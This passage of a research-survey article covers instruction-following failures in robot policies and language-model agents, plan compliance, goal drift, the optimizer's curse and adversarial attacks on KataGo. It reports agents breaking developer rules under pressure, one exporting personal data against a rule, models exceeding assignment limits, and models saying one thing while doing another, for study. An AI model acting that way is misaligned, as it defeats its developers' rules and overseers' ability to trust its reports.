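LIBERO's layouts leave the instruction little to add, and a short derivation in *APT* (2026) puts a limit on how much. Let v be the image, ℓ the instruction and a the demonstrated action, and let H stand for uncertainty, measured in bits. H(ℓ | v) is then the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. It limits how much the instruction can help in predicting the action:

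0 ≤ H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

The limit is 0.08 bits if 99% of the demonstrations in a scene take the bowl to the plate and 1% take it to the stove, and 1 bit if they are split evenly. When the limit is low, training tends towards a policy that uses only the image, because such a policy is simpler.

### Amplifying the instruction

Fang and colleagues' guidance rule multiplies the change that an instruction makes to the robot's action by a weight, ω. Suppose a plate and a stove are in opposite directions, and the arm would move 10 centimetres towards the plate with no instruction but only 4 centimetres when told "stove". The instruction has shifted the movement 6 centimetres towards the stove. Multiplying that shift by 1.5 still leaves the arm moving 1 centimetre towards the plate, while multiplying it by 3 moves the arm 8 centimetres towards the stove. Fang and colleagues used 3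 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relies more on the image, and 1.5 for the other two models, because larger weights made the movements less accurate.

On LIBERO-CF, guidance raised π0.5's success at the new tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%. When the action without the instruction came from a separate model that had never received instructions in training, success reached 21.7% and completions of the old task fell from 60.9% to 36.2%. Most of the benefit came from stopping the robot from doing the old task, since it completed only about one more new task for every three old tasks prevented.

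Guidance had mixed results on a real arm. The experimenters gave the policy π0.5 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and one demonstration for each of the others. When they asked for the left cup, the arm reached for the middle one in 8 of 10 trials without guidance and 7 of 10 with it. Guidance helped more in other scenes, and across all the real-robot tests it raised success by an average of 17.2 percentage points. It worked best alongside better data. With two demonstrations of the left cup, the arm succeeded in 4 of 10 trials without guidance and 8 of 10 with it. With none, it never succeeded, with or without guidance.

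### Instructions that retrieve the wrong task

A policy that disobeys often falls back on the task it learned in that scene, but Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* that the scene alone doesn't determine its behaviour. They altered the instruction or the scene in 381 trials with π0.5 and compared each movement with the trained ones. The robot did the original task in 52% of trials and a different trained task in 15%, and in a few it combined pieces of several. It did what the change required, or nearly so, in 27%, and its behaviour was incoherent in only 4%.

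Most of the switches to a different trained task happened in one group of scenes, where ten training tasks had shared a single layout. There the robot switched in 44 of 120 trials, compared with 15 of 261 elsewhere. This makes sense if the policy learned to use whichever cue distinguished the training tasks. It would then mostly follow the layout when the layout identified the task, but when only the words did, a new instruction could trigger a movement learned for a different task.

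The drive determined the target, but the policy used vision to reach it rather than replaying fixed movements. In nine trials, the experimenters asked for one object but put a different one in its usual place, then shifted that object by 10 centimetres. The arm went for the wrong object every time and followed it to its new position.

Chen, Hou and colleagues also corrected a fault in LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark they used. Its released code gave the policy the old instruction but scored it on the new task, so a robot that followed its instructions perfectly would have failed. After the correction, a simple program with access to every object's position completed 90 of 100 tasks with a newly named object, while π0.5 completed 11%.

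Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, traced the conflict inside the network. They swapped the positions of the requested object and another object but kept the instruction the same. π0.5 usually reached for the requested object's old location, even though the part of the network that processes the object's name was attending to the new one. The instruction can affect the action through the image, where it helps to locate the object, or by going directly to the part of the network that produces movements.

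| Connection cut | Reaches for the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Route through the image | 0 |
| Direct route | 64 |

The same instruction therefore directed the arm both towards the object and towards the object's old position. In the original scenes, cutting the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials. Both routes led to the same place in these scenes, so a standard test would not have revealed the conflict.

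This also exposes a weakness in guidance that amplifies the whole instruction, since it can strengthen the wrong pull along with the right one. Zhang, Li and colleagues adjust the two separately:

v′ = v + a·g − b·d.

Here v is the network's current adjustment to the planned movement, g is the contribution of the route through the image, and d is that of the direct route. The method sets b to 1, which removes the direct route's contribution, and uses a to strengthen the image route's. Success with swapped objects rose from 16.6% to 40.8% without retraining. But the method needs a contribution from the image route to strengthen. In π0, attention to the object's name did not follow the moved object, and neither cut produced a single reach for it.

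### The same demonstrations, different policies

A visual shortcut is an image feature that a policy uses instead of the instruction. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) created such shortcuts in *When Listening Becomes Easier* to see whether some models are more prone to them. In one simulated setup, the robot always placed a cube on the left when the background was brown and on the right when it was white. The experimenters then switched the backgrounds.

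π0 and π0.5 attempted the task that matched the background in every trial. SmolVLA, a smaller model, never did, although it had learned from the same demonstrations. It would be easy to credit the architecture, but a version of SmolVLA with the same architecture also followed the background every time. In that version, the part that produces movements had started from random weights instead of weights trained earlier on other robot tasks. SmolVLA wasn't obedient either. It completed only 5% of the tasks with switched backgrounds, so it had avoided the wrong task without managing the right one.

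Gerigk and colleagues then added a small classifier to the training. The classifier learns to identify the task from the image features, while training adjusts those features to make it fail. This makes the image a less stable guide to the task than the instruction. With this method, which they call task scrubbing, SmolVLA's success with switched backgrounds rose to 86% and π0's rose from 0% to 62%. π0.5 reached 39%, but its success on familiar combinations fell from 97% to 57%.

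In a similar test that used camera angles as the shortcut, task scrubbing worked in two of three training runs of π0.5. In the third, the policy still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time. The runs differed only in their random starting point, so engineers have to test each finished policy rather than rely on the training method. All of these experiments involved just two tasks, far fewer than a household robot would have to handle.

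### Training a policy to take commands

*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether close supervision by a planner can make up for a policy that follows instructions poorly. A vision-language planner monitored five policies in simulation. When it intervened only after detecting a failure, average success hardly changed. When it described the next step at every check, success fell from 69.4% to 56.5% for the three general-purpose policies, and from 62.8% to 45.8% for the two designed to follow instructions better.

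The content of the advice made little difference. After a failed attempt, the general-purpose policies succeeded 12.8% of the time when given a correction and 11.8% when given the opposite advice. Simply trying again with a different random seed succeeded 28.2% of the time.

Park, Kim and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training data, in which a single sentence usually covers a whole demonstration. The arm approaches, grasps and lifts while the words stay the same, so the policy can learn to treat them as a label for the task. When they retrained policies with a description of each segment, the arm moved in the direction a correction specified in about 84% of trials, compared with 53% before retraining and 50% by chance. Task success did not consistently improve, and none of the policies could reliably follow harder instructions, such as to take a specified path around a transparent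 barrier.

Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, took the same idea further and got much better results. They started with a large set of real-robot demonstrations with 38,000 task labels and used other AI models to write nearly two million more commands for the same movements. A command could name the whole task ("put the carrot in the pot"), a subtask ("reach for the carrot") or a motion ("move left"). It could also give an object's pixel position or a path of pixels for the gripper to follow, or combine several of these.

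A person first acted as the planner, giving commands at least two seconds apart. When the person could use every type of command, the robot completed nearly 100% of the tasks. Because a human chose the commands, this is the best evidence that the policy itself was controllable. When a trained planner gave the commands, a steerable version of the OpenVLA policy succeeded in 84.6% of trials, compared with 50.5% for the ordinary version on its own. For π0.5, the rates were 83.7% and 61.3%.

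Another experiment used Google's Gemini 3.0 as the planner on longer tasks. The robot completed an average of 64% of the steps when the planner could give only subtasks, and 84% when it could choose among several types of command. In one example with subtasks only, the planner told the robot to pick up a screw, and the robot picked up an ear of corn. The planner correctly told it to put the corn down and try again, but the robot picked up the corn again, then a mushroom, twice. With more types of command, a planner could have told the arm to move up and left.

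These tests measured whether the robot finished its tasks. Unlike LIBERO-CF, they did not command the robot to do one thing in a scene where it had been strongly trained to do another. The policy still showed some learned drives. It sometimes grasped an object it had just put down, undoing its progress. When told to "move left", it usually moved left towards something it could pick up. This helped when the object was the right one, and partly explains why such vague commands worked so well.

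### Architecture, training and the comparison with habit

On this evidence, obedience depends mainly on how engineers trained the policy, including any earlier training on other tasks. Architecture affects how easily a policy picks up shortcuts, but adding a planner does not remove them. Chen, Hou and colleagues provide the clearest comparison. They trained every version of a real robot's policy from the same π0.5 model, using 400 demonstrations. When all the demonstrations used one table layout, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. It succeeded in 30 when the demonstrations were spread over four layouts, so that the same instruction required different movements. Training on matched pairs from different layouts raised this to 35.

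A policy trained this way learns to obey only the parts of an instruction that varied in training. In simulation, the same method cut wrong placements from 29 of 30 trials to 3 when the instruction named a new destination. When the instruction named a new object, the robot still picked up the bowl, because every training instruction in that group had been about the bowl. Engineers can't test one kind of command and assume that the policy will follow the others, even within its training range.

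The failure resembles a habit because the knowledge needed for the right action can survive without controlling behaviour. Rats with infralimbic damage stayed goal-directed after long training, and cutting one route inside π0.5 more than doubled its reaches for the moved object. The robot also makes mistakes that look like human slips. When Fang and colleagues asked it to put only an apple on a tray, it often added a banana, as it had in training.

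The comparison with rats is limited because a rat's habit usually begins as goal-directed action, whereas π0.5 learned by copying. It may therefore never have acted for the sake of an outcome, and changing only its command is not directly equivalent to devaluing an outcome. Repetition also matters less than variety. When Chen, Hou and colleagues increased the original demonstrations from a quarter of the set to all of it, success after a change of task or object position stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on familiar tasks.

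People tend to correct a practised response if they have another half second, but extra time will not help a robot policy that has no slower process to replace the movement it has prepared. Engineers have to add such a process or retrain the policy.

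## Whether language-model agents carry out their own plans

Household robots often have one network for planning and another for movement, but in many language-model agents the same model writes the plan and chooses every action. The plan is part of the text that the model takes as input at each step, along with the user's request, the results of earlier actions and any error messages. The next action depends on all of that text and on whatever tendencies the model acquired in training.

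Such a plan is advisory, so the model can skip a step, such as running the tests, and still submit its work. Engineers can instead enforce a plan by having ordinary software store the steps and call the model to carry them out one at a time. The software then controls which step comes next, but not how the model does it.

### Following a plan that engineers wrote

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model fix bugs in real software projects. They tested four models in eight settings, mainly on 497 bugs from the SWE-bench Verified collection. In one setting, the agent got the standard four-phase plan: find the faulty code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with more tests. In the other seven, it got no plan, a plan with one phase missing (two versions), a plan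 with extra phases (two versions), a plan that put patching before reproducing the bug, or a reminder of the standard plan every five steps.

They score each run with the formula

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that occur in the run. Order is the largest share of the phases whose first occurrences follow the planned sequence. Fidelity drops below 1 when the agent adds phases that are not in the plan.

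| What the agent does | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find, reproduce, patch, validate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus the project's existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Reproduce, find, patch, validate | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Find, patch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |

The score does not always reflect the quality of an agent's work. An agent that completes only half the plan still gets 0.63. Running the project's existing tests lowers the score, even though it is sensible.

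Compliance varied by model. Devstral-small, a coding model, nearly always followed the phases in order. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test, mainly on easy bugs, and the two DeepSeek models skipped phases or did them out of order. On harder bugs that were less likely to have been in the models' training data, compliance was 13% lower on average, although that comparison includes only 31 bugs.

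Without a plan, the agents used workflows from their training. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still followed many of the standard plan's steps, while the DeepSeek models mostly went straight from finding the code to patching it. All four models fixed fewer bugs than they had with the plan. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop, although it had followed the plan least closely. A plan can therefore improve a model's choices even if the model doesn't carry it out in full.

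These trained workflows also persisted when the plan departed from them, as a learned drive would. When the plan put patching first, Devstral-small still tended to reproduce the bug first. When the plan left out reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still wrote reproduction tests, though less consistently than with no plan.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad plan does more harm than no plan. DeepSeek-R1's results add little support for this, because they are better evidence that the model is fragile than that the plan was harmful. When the plan left out reproduction, the model wrote commands in the wrong format on 349 bugs, and these errors eventually ended the runs.

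Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised success for all four models. Liu and colleagues think the reminders kept the agents from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated folders. But compliance with the plan improved only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the other three. The reminders may have helped the agents stay on task within each phase, which the compliance score does not measure.

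### Carrying out a plan of their own

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tests plans that the models wrote themselves. Each plan went into the context of a ReAct agent, in which the model repeatedly writes some reasoning, takes an action and reads the result. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out all the checkable steps of its plan in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. The table shows how often the agents passed.

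| Benchmark | Tasks | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Simulated household tasks | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| Mind2Web | Using websites | 45% | 36% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| WebArena | Using websites | 68% | 42% | 61% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three benchmarks, which omits Gemma's 12% on bugs. Even on WebArena, where the agents did best, they departed from their plans in at least about a third of runs.

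Agents were less likely to follow longer plans. In ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 followed 37% of plans with four or five steps and 21% of those with six or seven. A constant 80% chance of following each step would give similar rates, since 0.8^4.5 is about 0.37 and 0.8^6.5 is about 0.23. Gemma's rate fell from 50% to 5%, which is too steep a drop for a constant chance per step, so Gemma must have been less reliable at each step of the longer plans, perhaps because they belonged to harder tasks.

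These percentages are rough. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the checking program's agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, and the annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35. The test is also strict, because a single skipped step counts as failure.

### What changes when software enforces the plan

Oota and colleagues then wrote software to enforce four kinds of plan. These are DeepSeek-V4's success rates:

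| How the agent uses a plan | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44% | 38% |
| Plan in the context only | 48% | 36% |
| Enforced, with no revision | 56% | 37% |
| Enforced, with revision after each step | 63% | 40% |
| Enforced, with subgoals for separate workers | 84% | 44% |
| Enforced, with several plans tried and the best result kept | 92% | 40% |
| Model chooses one of the four enforced methods | 72% | 42% |

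When the plan was only in the model's context, agents succeeded on 48% of ALFWorld tasks and 36% of bug tasks. The best method that enforced a plan raised these rates to 92% and 44%. Holding the model to a fixed plan added only 8 points in ALFWorld and 1 point on bug tasks, so enforcement alone accounts for little of the improvement. The larger gains came from software that also divided the task into subgoals or tried several plans.

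An agent that tries several plans has an unfair advantage because it gets more attempts, but this does not explain the whole gain. When Oota and colleagues ran an ordinary ReAct agent three times and kept the best result, the method that tried several plans still scored 12 to 38 points higher in ALFWorld, depending on the model.

The models were also poor at choosing among the four methods. Their choices suited individual tasks no better than the same choices shuffled randomly across tasks. On WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded in 46% of tasks when it chose the method, compared with 47% when the plan was only placed in its context. Software can enforce the order of the steps, but a person or system still has to pick a good plan.

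### Knowing what to do and not doing it

Language models sometimes reach the right conclusion and then act differently, much like the prefrontal patients who stated a rule while breaking it. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that write a correct algorithm for a problem but do not follow it when asked to solve the problem. Running the algorithm as code avoids this failure and is a way of enforcing a plan.

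Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap between what Gemma 2 27B, an older Google model, works out it should do and what it does. The model had to choose repeatedly among buttons with unknown average rewards. A good strategy is to score each button by its average reward so far, plus a bonus that shrinks the more often the model has pressed the button, and press the one with the highest score. The model identified that button correctly 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. When the experimenters had it try every button at the start, it did almost as well as the ideal strategy. They also report that reinforcement learning narrows the gap.

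*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports that language-model agents playing poker nearly always made the move they had just announced. DeepSeek-Reasoner departed from its announcement in only 1.4% of 1,261 decisions. Most mistakes happened before the announcement. In about a third of the errors analysed, the agent had stated the correct rule and a plausible estimate of its chances, but announced a decision that did not follow from them. A plan may therefore stop influencing an agent well before the agent settles on its next action.

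Reasoning before acting helps models act as accurately as they judge. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tests whether models use an external tool when they need one. Qwen3-235B's judgments were correct more often than its actions, by 43 percentage points without reasoning and 2 with it.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked inside a model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, while it tried to fetch a key and reach a goal on a small grid. They estimated from its internal activity where it took itself to be, and from its choices how much it valued each position. If g is that value and s′ is the position after a move, the gap for a move a is

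R = max over a′ of E[g(s′) | a′] − E[g(s′) | a],

which is the expected value of the best move minus that of the move the model made. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the estimates of the model's position became less certain. The inferred values are a weak foundation, however. They predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after it, when guessing among four directions would get 25%. Three individual failures are easier to interpret: the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still moved into it.

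Engineers have had limited success in editing a model's internal activity so that its answers reflect the information contained there. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to spot medical emergencies, and it flagged only 65 of 144. Yet a classifier that read the model's internal activity gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless case 98% of the time. The most successful edit corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong.

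Larger and newer models can also recognise a problem and handle it badly. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, had four models order stock for a simulated importer for 26 weeks. The models had to infer hidden problems, such as a congested port, from noisy weekly reports. Their score is

skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference).

The simple rule ignores all signs of trouble. The reference program draws statistical inferences from the same reports, but it also has the probability of each kind of trouble.

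| Model | Hidden problems it named | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 |

Two of the models would have done better by ignoring the warning signs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, placed so many orders and paid so many fees in response to a two-week canal closure that it spent more than it saved. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. In 87% of the simulations with a spike in freight prices, it never used a free option to lock in the price, although it mentioned such spikes in its reasoning.

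These failures may come from faults in the plan rather than failures to follow it. A model can correctly diagnose a congested port and still miscalculate how much to order. Enforcing a plan that contains this error would not correct it.

### Goal drift and trained values

Goal drift is an agent's departure from its instructed goal as a task goes on. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained values contribute to it. They gave coding agents a standing rule and then a series of 12 programming requests. One rule, which favoured speed over security, was to rely on a stored login check instead of repeating the check for sensitive operations. The code contained comments in favour of security over speed.

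GPT-5 mini followed this rule at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking it in every run. It did not drift this way when the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed. In a similar test with privacy, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never broke a rule against anonymising data until comments urged them to protect privacy. They also followed a rule to anonymise data when comments argued against privacy. So it took both the trained preference and the pressure to make the models break the instruction. Trained values don't always favour caution, however. Grok Code Fast 1 exported personal data despite a rule to anonymise it, after comments argued that anonymising made the data less useful.

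This is some of the clearest evidence that learned drives can override written instructions in language-model agents. But some comments were attributed to security reviewers or lawyers, and an agent might reasonably treat those as new information. The models were also small, and each experiment had only ten runs.

Larger models are better at keeping to their assigned goal under simple pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told agents to maximise profit in a stock-trading simulation while messages urged them to protect the environment. They measured drift as the share of invested money in the wrong stocks for the assigned goal. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

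The result changed when the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. With reasoning turned on, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it, and only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. In a related test, many models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones. Unclear instructions can cause some of these failures, since GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when it was told that the whole budget, including existing holdings, had to serve the goal.

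Another of their tests resembles outcome devaluation. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, the experimenters rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch, but Sonnet with reasoning usually switched. The old behaviour may have persisted because the context still contained 15 steps of it. If so, deleting or summarising the history could remove much of its influence, which is far easier than retraining a robot that has practised the wrong movement.

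### Keeping to instructions over long tasks

An agent may neglect a plan because the plan is far back in the context or because it contains too many requirements. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes in ordinary conversations of 4 to 10 turns. Fourteen models had to write a final answer that met every formatting rule the user had given. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so in 48.4% of tasks. Most models succeeded only about a third as often with three rules as with one. Conversation length had no detectable effect, and the models broke early rules no more often than recent ones.

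Some kinds of extra text interfere less with newer models. *LIFT* (2026) found that each increase in the number of rules elsewhere in a document reduced success with a local rule by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Claude Opus 4.8.

Agents, however, often work with far longer contexts than a ten-turn conversation. *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?* (2026) reports that an agent running on Claude Opus 5 often performed worse when its instruction file exceeded about 150,000 characters. Its developers moved background material into a separate file and made the agent reread its instructions in every loop.

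Rereading keeps the instructions recent, but the agent can still fail to follow them. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a more reliable arrangement for a language model directing a robot arm. Software stores an obstacle's position outside the model's context and checks the route before the arm moves, much as a shield would. This check works however long the conversation gets, provided the stored position is correct.

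More capable models are not always more obedient. In *ScopeBench* (2026), eight models stayed within the limits of their assignment in 34.4% to 86.7% of runs, and the most capable ones differed widely. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the automatic judge tended to report violations that had not occurred. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which examines a security incident during a test, found that some frontier models answered questions about a situation one way and acted differently when they resumed the task. This mismatch was slight or absent in several newer models.

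### When leaving the plan is good judgement

An agent that abandons a bad plan may be doing the right thing. In the study by Liu and colleagues, each model working without a plan fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had failed to fix with the standard plan. Only 4 to 16 per model remained after the researchers allowed for random variation. In the cases they inspected, the plan had required a test that reproduced the bug, but the model wrote a faulty test and then kept changing its patch in a failed attempt to pass it. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring compliance with plans without trying to maximise it.

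This is a good argument against enforcing every plan rigidly, and the small gains from Oota and colleagues' fixed plans support it. But it doesn't justify an agent departing from its plan without saying so. An overseer sees the same mismatch between instructions and action when GPT-5 mini skips an unnecessary test as when it breaks a rule its developer set.

A better arrangement is to let the agent revise the plan but not ignore it. The agent would have to write down each change before acting on it, and software would refer any change that affected a fixed limit to a person and accept the rest. One of Oota and colleagues' enforced methods already updates the remaining steps after each result.

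Even when an agent writes a revised plan, the revision may not be what causes its next action. In the grid experiment by Okcu and colleagues, the model's preferred move typically settled about halfway through its reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the text also stated a choice, the preference nearly always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words). An agent could therefore write a revision that only justifies what it was already going to do. But the reasoning text also influenced the model's choices. When the researchers replaced it with text from a different decision, the model's move matched the replacement text. Engineers could test revised plans similarly, by swapping one for another and checking whether the next action changes.

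## What happens when the planner searches beyond what its model has learned

A planner can have the right values, and policies that follow its plans, and still choose a bad plan. The more plans it compares, the more likely it is to pick one that scores well because of an error. The search can also lead to actions unlike any in the training data, and the world model is least accurate for those actions. The planner can therefore cause a distribution shift even in a familiar kitchen with a familiar goal.

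### Why the planner overrates its best plan

Suppose all the plans are equally good, but each score contains a random error. The planner takes the highest score, so it takes the plan with the most flattering error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the planner on average overrates the winner by this much:

| Plans compared | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the winner | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

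These figures assume that the errors are independent, average zero and follow a bell curve. The effect is called the optimizer's curse, and *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits the idea to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates it to overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its training data.

Real plans differ in quality, which softens the effect. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that, in its simplest form, is

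overrating = (1 − h²) · σ · κ.

Here κ is the number from the table, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between plans. If real differences and errors are equally large, h² is 0.5. If each has a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 plans appears about 3.5 units better than average. Half of that advantage is error, but the other half is real, so the search was still worthwhile.

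Search does more damage when the model's errors are larger for some plans than for others. In an example with invented numbers, familiar plans have a true value of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. Unfamiliar plans have a true value of −3, but their errors have a standard deviation of 2 because the model has learned little about them.

| Plans of each kind | Best familiar score | Best unfamiliar score | Planner usually picks |
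|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Familiar |
| 100 | 1.3 | 2.0 | Unfamiliar |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.5 | Unfamiliar |

Ten times as much search makes the typical choice 3 units worse, even though its score goes up. A low average error on recorded data therefore doesn't show that a world model is safe to search. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that an error can be rare in the data and still determine the plan, because the optimiser keeps returning to the actions where the error is favourable.

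### A hierarchy that made planning worse

In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) found this problem when they added a high-level planner to LeWorldModel, a small JEPA world model. They froze the original model, so its own planner still chose the individual movements. The task was to push a T-shaped block into the position shown in a goal image.

The new planner searches over macro-actions, each a list of 32 numbers that stands for a short series of movements. For goals 50 steps away, the search works like this:

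1. The planner samples 1,500 random sequences of macro-actions.
2. The high-level model predicts where each sequence would end, and the planner measures the distance from there to the goal.
3. The planner keeps the 10 best sequences.
4. It samples new sequences similar to those 10 and repeats the process, for 40 rounds in all.
5. The first state predicted for the winning sequence becomes the subgoal for the planner below.

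The search therefore scores about 60,000 sequences for a single plan. The table shows how often the robot succeeded at three distances from the goal.

| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hierarchy | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Hierarchy, free search | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Hierarchy, search near training data | 88.7% | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| The same, with staged execution | 70.7% | 64.0% | 22.0% |

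With free search, the hierarchy made the robot perform worse at every distance. To find out which level was causing the problem, Caselli and colleagues replaced the subgoals at 50 steps with states from a recording in which the block reached the goal. Success rose to 73.3%, so the lower level could usually follow a good subgoal, and the search's subgoals caused most of the problem.

They then compared the model's predictions with the recorded states, for plans with two stages.

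| Source of the macro-actions | Error at first subgoal | Error at final state |
|---|---|---|
| The recording | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| The search | 0.347 | 0.011 |

The model predicted that the search's plans would end about 20 times closer to the right final state than the actions that had actually led there. But the plans' first subgoals, the only part the lower level receives, were about four times further from the recording. When Caselli and colleagues converted these subgoals into pictures, the pictures were blurred and didn't match positions the block could reach, which suggests that the subgoals weren't part of another valid route.

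*Search or Scoring?* (2026) describes a test from machine translation that distinguishes search faults from scoring faults. The experimenter compares the score of the system's choice with the score of a known correct answer. If the correct answer scores better, the search missed it, and if the system's choice scores better, the scoring is wrong. By this test, the high-level planner had a scoring fault, which more search would not fix.

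Caselli and colleagues instead kept the search near the training data by starting each candidate from a recorded sequence of macro-actions and letting the planner make only small changes to it. That raised success at 50 steps to 48.7%, still below the planner without a hierarchy. Adding staged execution, in which the planner makes one plan at the start and works through the subgoals on a fixed timetable, raised success to 64.0%. Staged execution with free search reached only 42.0%, so the improvement needed both changes. At 75 steps, the best success rate was only 32.7%, and staged execution did worse than regular replanning, probably because the planner cannot revise its subgoals after an early mistake.

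The optimizer's curse slightly affects these figures too. Each is the best result from several planner settings, and the hierarchical planners were tested with more settings than the one without a hierarchy, so the gain from 52.7% to 64.0% is probably a little exaggerated. The comparison between free and restricted search is fairer because both used the same settings.

Caselli and colleagues caution that larger models do better, so their results do not show a general limit of hierarchical planning. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports success rates of 78% at 50 steps and 61% at 75 on the same kind of task with a larger model. Without a hierarchy, that model scored 55% and 17%, almost the same as LeWorldModel. But its high-level planner also kept macro-actions within the range seen in training, so its success is not evidence that unrestricted search is safe.

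Other planners have the same problem. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved. With the standard planner, longer planning increased the model's confidence in the plan but made the plan worse.

### What search did and did not repair in Go

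The Go program KataGo provides a longer record of how search interacts with learned errors. Like AlphaZero, it combines search with a learned value function. The rules of Go are built in, so it always computes the position after a move correctly, but its estimate of that position's value can be wrong.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program to find such misjudgements. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The attacker itself loses to human amateurs.

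KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. This defeated the original attacker, but researchers trained new attackers. The later figures in the table come from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, and from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024). The table gives the amount of search in visits, the steps the program takes to explore continuations before a move.

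| KataGo version | Visits per move | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | No search | 100% |
| 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022 | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

More search helped each time, but not enough. At ten million visits per move, which take over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, the 2022 version still lost most of its games. This is likely because search corrects a misjudgement only when it reaches the capture itself. Until then, it compares positions whose learned values are wrong in the same way, so the errors don't cancel out.

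More search almost completely fixed some weaknesses but left others. Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. A newly trained attacker beat the resulting program in 81% of games when the program used 512 search visits per move, but in only 4% when it used 4,096. Another attacker still won 42% of games against the same program at 65,536 visits. Someone who tested only the first attacker might have wrongly concluded that a few thousand visits were enough.

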